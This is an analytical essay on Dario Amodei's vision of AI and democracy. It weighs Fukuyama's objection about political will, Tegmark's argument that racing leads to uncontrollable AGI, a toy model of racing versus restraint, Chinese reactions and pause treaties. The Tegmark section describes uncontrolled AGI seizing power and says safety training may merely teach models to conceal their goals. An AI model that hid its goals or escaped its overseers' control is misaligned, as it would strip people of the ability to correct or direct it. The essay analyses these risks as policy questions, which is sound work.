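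Fukuyama has made the fullest version of the objection. Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, recalls a presentation by an engineer at a leading AI company, who suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good water system looks like. The trouble is that:

- residents don't want to pay higher bills;
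- unionised workers at the water authority fear losing their jobs to automation;
- shopkeepers don't want anyone digging up the street;
- the finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes;
- in many places, armed gangs buy water cheaply, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who interferes.

He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand all this, but "it will have no way of overcoming them". He is writing mainly about economic growth and does not mention Amodei, but the same people would obstruct most reforms to public services.

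He gave Walker two further reasons for doubt. The first was that political intelligence, unlike mathematical intelligence, is "completely contextual". He said a policy that works in China may fail in India, and one that works in one Indian state may fail in another. The best leaders also draw on experiences that help them understand how other people feel, and he doubted that a computer could weigh all this properly. The second was that nobody wants to give up power, however good the machine's advice.

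The first of these reasons seems weaker to me than the second. An AI that had read all the council minutes in Uttar Pradesh and could talk with a million of its residents might know more about local politics than any minister. But that knowledge would not help it win over people who understand a reform and oppose it because they would lose from it.

Fukuyama's recent comments on the American state partly support Amodei. In *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy*, an interview with Bauer (2026), he discusses how excessive procedure hampers American government and drives voters towards populists. This is close to Amodei's footnote about cynicism, but Fukuyama traces the problem to politics. In Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), he blames decades of suspicion of the state, on the left as well as the right, for helping to produce the country's current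 crisis. People who distrust officials constrain them with rules, the officials then perform badly, and people distrust them more.

AI could help officials get through the procedures faster. For example, a planning office might produce an environmental review in a day. But opponents of the project could also use AI to produce five hundred pages of objections in an afternoon, and officials would have to answer them.

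### Ways around the obstacle

The best reply to Fukuyama starts from Amodei's point that intelligence, given time, "increasingly routes around the other factors". AI might help a city get around the obstacles to fixing its water system. Engineers can already replace some pipes without digging up the whole street, and AI might make such methods cheaper. It could also work out which workers would lose their jobs and what it would cost to retrain or compensate them, and find a loan that the city could repay with the money it saved by reducing leaks. If AI also made the country richer, there would be more money to buy off people who stood to lose from reform. Fukuyama himself writes that "what we don't have is an implementation plan" for a particular city, and a plan is the kind of thing that intelligence can supply. None of this deals with the armed gangs, but it might shrink the coalition against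 reform enough for a competent mayor to win.

Amodei argues that several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century because planners chose a few key policies, such as promoting exports. He takes this as evidence that governments gain a lot from making decisions more intelligently. It is decent evidence, but South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships for much of their boom, so their planners, though clever, also had less need to win people's consent.

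In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that superhuman AI will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. They class AI with bureaucracies and markets, as a means of reorganising relations among people. They intend this as a correction to grand predictions like Amodei's, but it leaves room for large effects. Bureaucracy changed what governments could do without making anyone more intelligent. Tyrants used it as readily as parliaments did, so the comparison gives no assurance that AI will favour democracies.

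When discussing people who might refuse AI's benefits, Amodei notes that individuals usually adopt new technology eventually, while the technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to need a collective political decision. This distinction helps sort his own proposals, since some need far more people to agree than others.

| Proposal | What it needs besides intelligence | Who has to agree first |
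|---|---|---|
| AI aid for judges | Trust in the model and in the tests for bias | Courts, and probably legislators |
| Monitoring for rights violations | Willingness to punish officials | The police and courts, or someone with power over them |
| Finding common ground | Willingness to compromise | Officials, if the result is to have any effect |
| Help with claims | Money to pay the extra claims | Hardly anyone, if the AI works for the claimant |
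| Adviser for dissidents | Courage, and police who hold back | Nobody, if the ruler can't block it |

The objection about political will is strongest against the first three proposals. It is weaker against help with claims, which a charity or company could offer without waiting for the government to reform. The adviser for dissidents also needs no permission, but its users might go to prison.

A government may also have the will to adopt AI but use it for the wrong ends. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) discusses the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk unofficially led in 2025. It says Musk's vision of government run with AI has more to do with consolidating power than with benefiting the public, but that a different administration could use the same technology for better ends. The same model might run both Amodei's assistant for claimants and an automated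 system for cutting them off.

In *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, Fukuyama warns that people will delegate too much authority to machines, so he does not think that politics will keep AI out of government. This is consistent with his scepticism about the water system, because a tired finance minister can let an AI decide the budget even if the AI may be unable to make him or her care about water.

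By January 2026 Amodei was closer to his critics. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems are mature enough to wield the power AI will bring. He also describes his 2024 essay as the dream of a civilisation that "had made it through to adulthood". On that reading, the 2024 essay assumed much of the political maturity that Fukuyama and Arena Magazine find missing.

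Amodei adds "within ethical limits" when he writes about finding ways around constraints that come from people. Residents who refuse to pay more for water may be short-sighted, but the decision is partly theirs. An AI could help their mayor either find an offer they would accept or lay new pipes without asking them.

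## The case against racing for the lead

AI can help a government only if it does what officials ask, and Amodei's 2024 essay assumed that it would. Max Tegmark disputed that assumption in *The Hopium Wars*, published the same month and the best-known attack on Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies. He argued that a race for the lead would end with AI that nobody could control, in which case it would hardly matter which country built it first.

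### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark's argument has five steps:

1. When Amodei's plan calls for "scaling quickly", it means racing to build AGI, which Tegmark defines as AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people.
2. If the West races, China will almost certainly race too.
3. Both sides will then cut corners on safety, because each is afraid of losing.
4. Engineers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so in a race they will build it first.
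5. Uncontrolled AGI will take power from its makers and from everyone else.

Tegmark calls the race for the lead in AI a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner would end up no better off than the loser. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", but Tegmark expects an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Tegmark points out that people built aeroplanes long before they could build a mechanical bird, and he thinks they are now building thinking machines without understanding brains. Companies mostly train their models not to say bad things, which may do nothing to change the models' goals. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling such combinations had barely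 begun.

Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, since it would have reason to share it: even if it lost the race, it would want the winner's AI to be under control. A company might still have part of a solution and keep it secret for commercial reasons. But Amodei accepts the general point and wants companies to publish their safety methods so that competitors can adopt them.

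The second step of Tegmark's argument is weaker than it looks. American racing may well make China race, but the argument also depends on American restraint making China hold back. If China would build AGI whatever the Americans did, a country that dropped out of the race would still suffer the consequences.

### Tool AI

Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He thinks it could deliver nearly everything that excites people about AI, including new medicines, safer roads and better teaching.

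Governments would set safety standards for AI as they do for drugs and aircraft, with light rules for harmless tools and strict ones for dangerous tools. Makers of the most dangerous tools would have to quantify the risk. By Tegmark's figures, a jet engine must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and a nuclear reactor must have a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. AGI would need a similar guarantee. Nobody could give one without solving the problem of controlling it, so until then companies could not release AGI, or even develop versions that might escape control. They would have a strong incentive to solve the problem, because controllable AGI would be extremely profitable. Tegmark thinks it would be worth waiting another couple of decades.

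Tegmark expects each country to adopt such standards for its own sake, since no government wants its companies to release something that could overthrow it. The United States and China would then harmonise their rules and join in "strong-arming" other countries, so that developers could not move somewhere laxer. He calls this a détente. He also writes that all of humanity should have a say in its destiny, which is hard to reconcile with two governments forcing their rules on the rest. Voters in Brazil would have no more say over those rules than over the rules of Amodei's coalition, and one of the two governments writing them would be an autocracy.

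Commenters on the essay raised several objections:

- **The name is misleading.** Most people who hear "tool AI" imagine something like a hammer, which does nothing until someone picks it up. Tegmark's definition also covers AI agents that work on their own, provided that people can control them. His advice then comes close to "build AI safely", without saying how.
- **Tools can build other things.** A harmless assistant might be one request away from writing the code for a dangerous AI. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would presumably ban the most capable unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.
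- **Nobody can prove enough.** One commenter doubted that any proof could cover every harmful thing an AI might do in the world, and preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards.
- **Refusing to play is not enough.** The other players have to agree, and countries have a poor record of agreeing on nuclear weapons and the climate.

The first objection understates how much the proposal would change the law, since companies would have to prove safety before release. The second has grown stronger since 2024 because AI now does much of the work of building its successors, so regulators would have to restrict some very useful tools. The third may be the most serious, because engineers can test a jet engine for thousands of hours but can't rehearse an AI takeover. Tegmark's standard might therefore amount to a permanent ban, though he would probably prefer that to guessing whether a system is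 safe.

### Weighing two disasters

One commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI or permanent autocracy is the greater danger. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of doom at 5 to 25%, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent autocracy at 50 to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. A small model shows how much the case against racing depends on estimates like these.

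Suppose that racing brings a probability *p* of losing control, and that restraint lowers it to *p′*. Losing control has a cost *L*. Restraint also brings a probability *q* that an autocracy comes to dominate the world, at a cost *A*. To keep the sum simple, assume that democracies always win if they race. Racing then has an expected cost of *pL*, and restraint has an expected cost of *p′L + qA*. Restraint is better when

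(*p* − *p′*)*L* > *qA*

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist about control both rate the harm of losing control at 100 and the harm of autocratic dominance at 50. They also agree that there is a 40% chance that China would build powerful AI even if the democracies held back. They disagree only about the chance that whoever builds it would lose control, which the pessimist puts at 50% and the optimist at 10%.

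For the pessimist, the 40% chance that China goes ahead splits into a 20% chance that China builds the AI and loses control of it (*p′*) and a 20% chance that China keeps control and dominates (*q*). For the optimist, the two chances are 4% and 36%.

| | Pessimist about control | Optimist about control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control if democracies race (*p*) | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of losing control if they hold back (*p′*) | 20% | 4% |
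| Chance of autocratic dominance if they hold back (*q*) | 20% | 36% |
| Expected gain from restraint, (*p* − *p′*)*L* | 30 | 6 |
| Expected cost of restraint, *qA* | 10 | 18 |
| Better choice | Restraint | Racing |

The numbers are invented, but they show how two people who care about the same things can reach opposite conclusions. If both decided that autocracy was as bad as losing control, and doubled *A* to 100, neither would change sides. The person who is more optimistic about control has more reason to fear autocracy, because a dictator can dominate the world only with AI that obeys him.

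The chance that China goes ahead alone matters just as much. The pessimist favours restraint if that chance is below about 67%, and the optimist only if it is below about 18%. If China were certain to go ahead, even the pessimist would race, because restraint would leave the chance of losing control at 50% and add a 50% chance of autocratic dominance.

Tegmark answers that a country in a suicide race gains nothing by cheating. That argument works if both governments are sure they are in one. But an optimistic government would see an ordinary arms race, so a pessimistic one would have good reason not to trust it.

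The model leaves out the benefits that restraint would delay, such as cures for diseases. It also includes no harm from a democratic government or a company gaining the same dominance, and no option between racing and holding back.

### Is a Chinese lead so dangerous?

Other critics think that Amodei exaggerates the danger from an autocracy with the best AI. Some objected to his January 2026 essay on the grounds that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, not whether it threatens other countries. Amodei himself had written that the Chinese people were the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression. These critics would judge the threat to other countries by how aggressive a government is. Democracies can be aggressive too, as the United States was when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

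This correction is fair, but the danger remains. China claims Taiwan, whose 23 million people elect their own government, and has refused to rule out taking it by force. A decisive military lead could allow China to end self-government there even if its leaders had no ambitions elsewhere.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what a lead is. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. Bauschard argues that the gap that matters is one that lets one side do something to the other, such as attack its weapons and infrastructure in ways it can't detect or repair. He asks how large that gap is, whether the other side has countermeasures, and whether the gap would survive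 the next model release. Amodei's example of a Chinese threat is AI-driven drones, which take more than a better model to build.

History gives Bauschard some support. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years communists took over Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The bomb may have deterred something worse, but it didn't let the Americans dictate terms. AI might be easier to use than a weapon that destroys whole cities, so the comparison doesn't settle the question, but it does mean Amodei has to explain how a lead becomes domination.

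Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for fearing that AI will escape human control and then assuming that it will obey the Chinese government. That is slightly unfair, because Amodei considers both cases in the passage Bauschard quotes. He writes that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. The same passage also claims that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks. Shultz makes the better objection that OpenAI had just admitted to six more examples of concerning behaviour by its models.

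A lead can also make one country safer while making the world more dangerous. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. A state arms to defend itself, and its rivals arm too because they can't be sure of its intentions. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if they believed American companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming American lead could look to them like "a closing window". Some German generals reasoned this way before 1914 and wanted to fight Russia before it finished modernising its army. But the Soviet Union did not attack the United States during the American nuclear monopoly. It built its own bomb, which is roughly what Tegmark expects China to do with AGI.

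### How the plan looks from China

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for coordination with China on safety but also proposed measures against Chinese developers that would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Within two days, China's Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that an editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

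The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese specialists for an article that the Russian state outlet Sputnik carried as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, thought it contradictory to say that pacing requires China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open-weight models, which compete with Claude on price and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said Amodei had combined safety, national security and commercial interests in a single framework. Liu added that technology companies have strong short-term reasons to portray AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is.

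State media selected these comments, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese researchers think in general. But the merits of Xiang's complaint don't depend on who printed it, and American critics have made it too.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai examined an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause in more detail. They noted that it required leading developers in several countries to stop together, and others to be able to verify that they had. The United States and China would therefore both have to take part. The researchers also described the proposal as part of a longer Anthropic campaign that included defence work, cybersecurity and policy lobbying. A reader who accepts that account can agree that a joint pause makes sense and still be suspicious of Anthropic.

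In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his programming skills within a year, and he mourns this. He keeps working because other companies would end his career the same way if he stopped, so he says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and he thinks everyone should have cheap and open access to it.

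This is one man's account, but it closely fits Tegmark's second step. The prospect of an American company in permanent control gives Liu a reason to help a Chinese company catch up. He fears a world in which a few technology companies hold most of the resources and everyone else makes do with weak AI. An American voter could share that fear, which isn't really about democracy.

### Treaties against superintelligence

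If racing is as dangerous as Tegmark believes, and stopping alone does little good, the remaining option is for all developers to stop together. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. The second condition gives citizens something close to a veto, although the statement doesn't explain how to measure public support in a country without free elections.

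The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty the following month. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power developers could use to train a model, and would ban research that brought superintelligence closer. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track advanced chips and check what the chips' owners used them for.

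Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This plan addresses the weakness in Tegmark's second step, because it tests whether China would hold back before the United States gives up the option of racing. The drawback is that China could keep working during the talks.

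AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow China a little, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

The terms of a treaty may be harder to settle than the inspections. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual one. China would object to a treaty that froze AI where it stands, because that would preserve the American lead, but letting China catch up first would give away the lead that Amodei wants to keep. The Toda Peace Institute would start with a United Nations process on verification, arguing that democracies earn their standing as rule-makers by letting others help write the rules.

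Amodei is more hopeful about a narrow agreement. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons.

### How much has Amodei conceded?

Amodei has three main replies to people who want to stop, the first of which concerns timing. He wrote in September 2026 that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the dangers of AI agents on that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. His reasoning therefore supports a pause now, although it is a good answer to the people who wanted one in 2023.

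Amodei's second reply is that careful developers can make the risks "very small", so he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice". In the model, *p* would then depend on how companies behave as well as on whether they race. He wants Anthropic to set an example that others follow, which he calls a Race to the Top. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is running both the race for the lead and the Race to the Top, and drawing its competitors into both. That is a bad tradeoff if, as Mowshowitz believes, the best safety practices are still far from good enough.

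The third reply concerns China. Amodei's rule is that democracies may slow down only as far as their lead allows. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks even that would concede too much. Others think democracies could safely be more cautious than Amodei's rule suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI improves, computing power can increasingly do the work of researchers and other workers, so a few months' delay in the best AI model might do the United States little harm. In the model, *q* would stay low even if the Americans slowed down.

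In supporting pacing, Amodei concedes a good deal to Tegmark. He now agrees that competition makes the risks worse, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that a solution needs China. He was also among the more than 1,100 employees who signed the open letter on pacing in July 2026, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). But he has not accepted that the race has no winner. His position is consistent with growing more pessimistic about control while still expecting China to go ahead alone.

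Amodei concedes less in his practical proposals than in his arguments. In September he hoped for an extra year or two. In November he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which Lifland expects to set back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and better modelling would not close so large a gap.

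Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should set its own speed when Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The objection goes beyond Anthropic's profits, because whether to race depends on how likely people think each disaster is and how bad it would be. Experts can help estimate the probabilities, but they have no special authority on how bad the disasters would be. Tegmark predicts that people who would welcome AI replacing humanity would lose a global referendum on it. Nobody has held a vote on the harder choice between a greater risk of losing control of AI and a greater risk of living under another country's dictator.

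## Do citizens govern, or are they governed better?

Some voters would not mind if others made that choice for them and chose well, while other voters would want to make it themselves, even at the risk of getting it wrong. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Scharpf (1998) includes both attitudes in democratic theory. He asks what could give people a moral duty to obey a government whose decisions they dislike, and bases his answer on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people.

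Under input legitimacy (government by the people), citizens ought to obey because the laws express what they want. Under output legitimacy (government for the people), they ought to obey because the government serves their common interest and deals with problems they couldn't solve alone.

Scharpf puts courts and constitutional rights on the output side because they stop majorities from abusing their power. He argues that a government resting on the will of the people alone would be safe only if the majority cared about the minority's welfare, and he gives Nazi Germany and Bosnia as places where it did not. Amodei's proposals for existing democracies are mostly meant to improve output. Every democracy needs good output, so this focus is a fault only if citizens lose some of their say in exchange.

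### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, explains how they might lose it. Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, calls a system of government an algocracy if it relies on computer algorithms to collect and organise the information behind its decisions, in ways that limit what people can do within it. He does not mean that machines have seized power, and he uses the word neutrally. His argument is short:

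1. A legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the government's legitimacy.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with space, so a saucepan may end up beside a dictionary. This saves space, but the workers can't find anything until the software tells them where to walk. They know what the system is for, but Danaher thinks that isn't enough when the system belongs to a tax authority, because citizens should be able to examine the factors that lead to an audit and argue about them.

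Amodei hopes that researchers will be able to find hidden bias by looking inside AI models. Danaher argues that only experts could follow the explanation, so citizens and even judges would have to take their word for it, and that rule by experts is a poor substitute for taking part. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a category called throughput, which fits Amodei's idea better than input or output. It covers how accountable, transparent and open to consultation a government's internal workings are. Inspecting a model would improve throughput. A defendant could be surer that the court had used a sound method, but would have no more influence over the law.

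*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disputes Danaher's starting point. It argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public, and that such obligations may not apply to an algorithm in the same way as to a person. This helps with Amodei's courtroom, where a judge owes the defendant reasons. If the judge can give good reasons, nobody needs to understand the neural network that helped to find them, just as nobody needs to understand the judge's brain. But a judge who can only report that the model recommended four years has failed in that duty, however accurate the model is.

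### Who does what under each proposal

The table applies the tests of self-government to six of Amodei's proposals. Because he seldom says who would do what, many entries are based on the assumption that existing institutions would keep their present roles.

| Proposal | Who sets the agenda | Who decides | Who can contest the result | What the citizen does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI aid for judges | Legislators, prosecutors and litigants | The judge, with the AI's advice | The parties, on appeal | Appears in court, or sits on a jury |
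| Monitoring for rights violations | Whoever chooses what the AI looks for | A court or a police authority | The victim, if the findings are public | Receives protection, and may sue |
| Finding common ground | Whoever asks the question | Officials, unless they promise to follow the result | Participants, by refusing to agree | Gives opinions and responds to other people's |
| Help with claims | The legislature that created the benefit | The agency | The claimant, on appeal | Applies |
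| Adviser for dissidents | The dissidents | The dissidents, and everyone who joins them or stays at home | The regime, by force | Organises, protests and takes the risk |
| The entente | The leading governments and AI companies | The governments | Voters in member countries, at the next election | Votes, or lives outside the coalition and has no vote on it |

Only the dissidents in Amodei's vision set their own agenda. They choose the grievance, the tactic and when to act, and the AI advises them. It is odd that the people who govern themselves most live under dictators. Amodei doesn't imagine a superhuman campaign adviser for someone in a democracy who wants to stop a motorway or unseat a governor, although the same AI could presumably help them. One reason for caution might be that the motorway's builders would have an adviser too.

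The search for common ground is the only domestic proposal in which citizens say what they want on an open question. Amodei doesn't say who would write the question or whether anyone would have to act on the answer, and how much power citizens gain depends on both. If officials can ignore the answer, the process would serve only as a high-quality opinion poll.

Citizens decide nothing when AI helps them with claims, but few people want tasks like renewing a driving licence to involve self-government. Courts are a harder case because ordinary citizens decide some verdicts in countries with juries. Amodei discusses judges but not jurors, who might find it very difficult to disagree with an AI that the court had presented as impartial.

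The entente raises a problem that Scharpf found in the European economy of the 1990s. In a democracy, the people who choose a policy are supposed to be roughly the people who live with it. But when the German central bank set interest rates, it could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for its policy. A coalition that controlled the supply of AI could affect outsiders far more, even if it treated them generously.

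### People who say no

Amodei's views on refusal are also evidence of how far he wants citizens to govern. He objects on principle to handing economic policy to an AI, and he also doubts that an AI could run an economy, which he thinks is too complex for central management. He mentions the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. The objection on principle matters more, because it would still apply if Brynjolfsson were right.

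Yet he also imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers". The two ideas are compatible if the AI minister adjusts a few policies, as he says the East Asian planners did, rather than running everything. An AI central banker would also have a precedent, since most democracies already let unelected officials set interest rates. Legislatures give those officials a goal and can change it. They could do the same with an AI, provided they understood its work well enough to know when it was failing.

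Amodei asks how poor countries could adopt AI ministers without losing self-determination, and he seems to assume that they should adopt them. He also writes about persuading governments, which can agree without consulting their people. If a military ruler installed an AI finance minister, the country would have exercised self-determination only in the sense that no foreigner had forced the decision.

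His discussion of people who refuse AI's benefits has a similar tension. He says it isn't ethically acceptable to coerce them, and proposes improving public understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. But he calls their refusal "the opt-out problem" and compares it to the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites. He fears that the people "least able to make good decisions" will reject the technologies that would improve their decisions, and may fall so far behind that they form an underclass.

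This could certainly happen. But describing it this way risks treating every refusal as poor judgement, even when the person refusing is right. The original Luddites understood quite well what the machines would do to them. They were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s because their wages were collapsing. Most had no vote, and trade unions were illegal.

The people of a country can also refuse a technology by voting. In 1978 Austria had a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but 50.5% of voters in a referendum decided against opening it, and it never opened. Amodei lists nuclear power among the advances that regulation or misplaced fears have held back, and many engineers would say the same of Zwentendorf. The decision was expensive, but the Austrians were still governing themselves when they made it.

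Individuals could not opt out of some of the benefits Amodei describes. He likes the idea of wiping out malarial mosquitoes with gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population, because this takes "one or a few centralized actions", whereas a medical campaign has to treat millions of people one by one. A villager can refuse an injection, but she could accept or refuse a gene drive only through politics, and Amodei does not say who should authorise the release.

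### Is the destination already settled?

Amodei writes that democracy is "among other things a form of self-expression". He is explaining why people want democracy once they have met their other needs, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as his definition. A vote expresses something, but it can also remove a government, whereas people can express themselves even in a country where nobody in power has to listen.

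A blogger, candide-guevara, asks why anyone should promote democracy if drugs could make people perfectly happy under an authoritarian regime. Amodei hopes that better mental health will turn people against authoritarian leaders. If that hope proved wrong, he would still have a reason to promote democracy that doesn't depend on whether autonomy makes people happy. He thinks it is intuitively right that people should have "autonomy and responsibility over their own lives and choices".

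Near the end of the essay, Amodei calls his vision of the future "overdetermined", as if every attempt to imagine a good world led to roughly the same place. That vision includes democracy and the rule of law, which are ways for people to go on disagreeing, so accepting it would still leave voters more to decide than how fast to get there. They could agree that there should be elections, for example, without agreeing on who should win them. In the same passage he admits that his vision contains "political choices that not everyone will agree with".

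His literary example is less reassuring. He compares his principles to those of the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Superhuman machines called Minds run most of the Culture, and its human citizens live in great freedom and comfort and vote on some matters. Amodei recounts how the hero of *The Player of Games* defeats a cruel emperor at the game the empire uses to choose its leaders. He treats this as a victory for the Culture's values, but leaves out that the Culture's machines manoeuvred the hero into travelling to the empire and used him, without telling him, to bring it down.

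Amodei is generally careful to protect people from force, but he says much less about how they could refuse because they know something the AI does not.

### An AI parent, and too much agreement

In the essay's last part, on work and meaning, Amodei wonders how people will live once AI can do nearly every job more cheaply. One possibility he mentions is an economy in which AI systems give people resources based on what the systems judge worth rewarding. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak finds this "AI parent" rather close to a benevolent dictator. He also asks whether Amodei's country of geniuses in a datacenter would be ruled by the company that owns the building or by the AI itself.

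Barak works on AI safety at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and wrote after a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He acknowledges that Amodei is unsure about the whole matter. Amodei offers the AI economy as one of several guesses, alongside a universal basic income, and says all of them have "tons of possible problems". He also wants society to discuss how to organise the economy. He does not recommend an AI parent, but it is revealing that he includes one in a list of solutions without mentioning that the people it looked after would have no obvious way to dismiss it.

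Barak's question about the ruler applies to nearly every proposal in the table. He argues that no single party should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that even a well-trained model's good character can't replace the democratic process. He writes that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, without needing every president to be a saint or a genius. He also notes that the California computer enthusiasts who loved Brautigan's poem in the 1970s wanted small, cheap machines that would take power away from large organisations. Frontier AI has so far required ever larger data centres. Arena Magazine questions whether people want machines to watch over them, as the poem imagines, and prefers to think of AI as a tool for human ambition.

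In *Dario Amodei's dreamy liberalism*, Richard D. North (2025), a conservative British writer, objects to Amodei's proposal to use computers to produce consensus, which North says is mostly what Amodei wants them for. North thinks liberal democracies exist to hold competing views in a shifting tension, and that politics achieves "about as much co-operation as humans can bear". He quotes John Stuart Mill on how truth becomes clearer when it collides with error, and says he would rather rely on "hustings, argument, evidence, and elections".

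North is right that Amodei has little to say about opposition parties, strikes or campaigns in democracies. But Amodei asks for compromise as well as consensus, and people who compromise still disagree. Scharpf also complicates North's case by rating consensus highly as input, since people who have consented to a decision can't complain that someone imposed it on them. He worries about output, because a search for agreement may end with no decision.

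Amodei's suggestion that AI could "drive consensus among citizens" is a problem because input legitimacy requires the authentic expression of what people want. An AI might show two neighbours that they already want the same bus route, or it might keep rewording the proposal until they stop resisting. Their agreement is their own only in the first case, but the vote count would be the same in both.

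Another worry is economic, and Amodei has expressed it himself. He told the news site Axios in 2025 that democracy's balance of power "is premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value", a remark Butterick uses as an epigraph in *Extinction-level capitalism*. Workers can strike, and a government that needs their taxes has to keep them reasonably content. *liberty by design* asks how people will influence companies and governments once they no longer supply the labour that runs them. None of Amodei's proposals for courts and services would restore that leverage, so citizens who had lost it would be treated well only for as long as someone chose to do so.

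### Why good government might help people govern

The best defence of Amodei is that much of what he proposes would put people in a position to govern. In Mississippi before 1965, for example, people who wanted to register to vote had to interpret a section of the state constitution to the satisfaction of a local registrar. Amodei thinks people apply vague standards like this with bias, and registrars used this one to turn away Black applicants, including teachers. Only about 7% of eligible Black residents were on the electoral roll. An impartial examiner would have registered many more of them, so a fairer process would also have increased self-government.

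Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, suggests that members of a privileged majority may dislike automated decisions because biased officials treat them better. Danaher doesn't endorse this suggestion, since software can inherit its makers' biases, but he concedes that a careful system might treat people more fairly than officials do. People who object that algorithms exclude citizens should therefore ask which citizens officials already exclude.

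Better public services can also help people take part in politics. A mother who spends less time arguing with the benefits office has more time for the school board. Older Americans became much more active in politics as Social Security expanded, partly because it gave them the means to participate and a benefit to defend. Better information has a similar effect, if AI provides it, because a voter who knows what the council spends on roads can make more specific demands about them.

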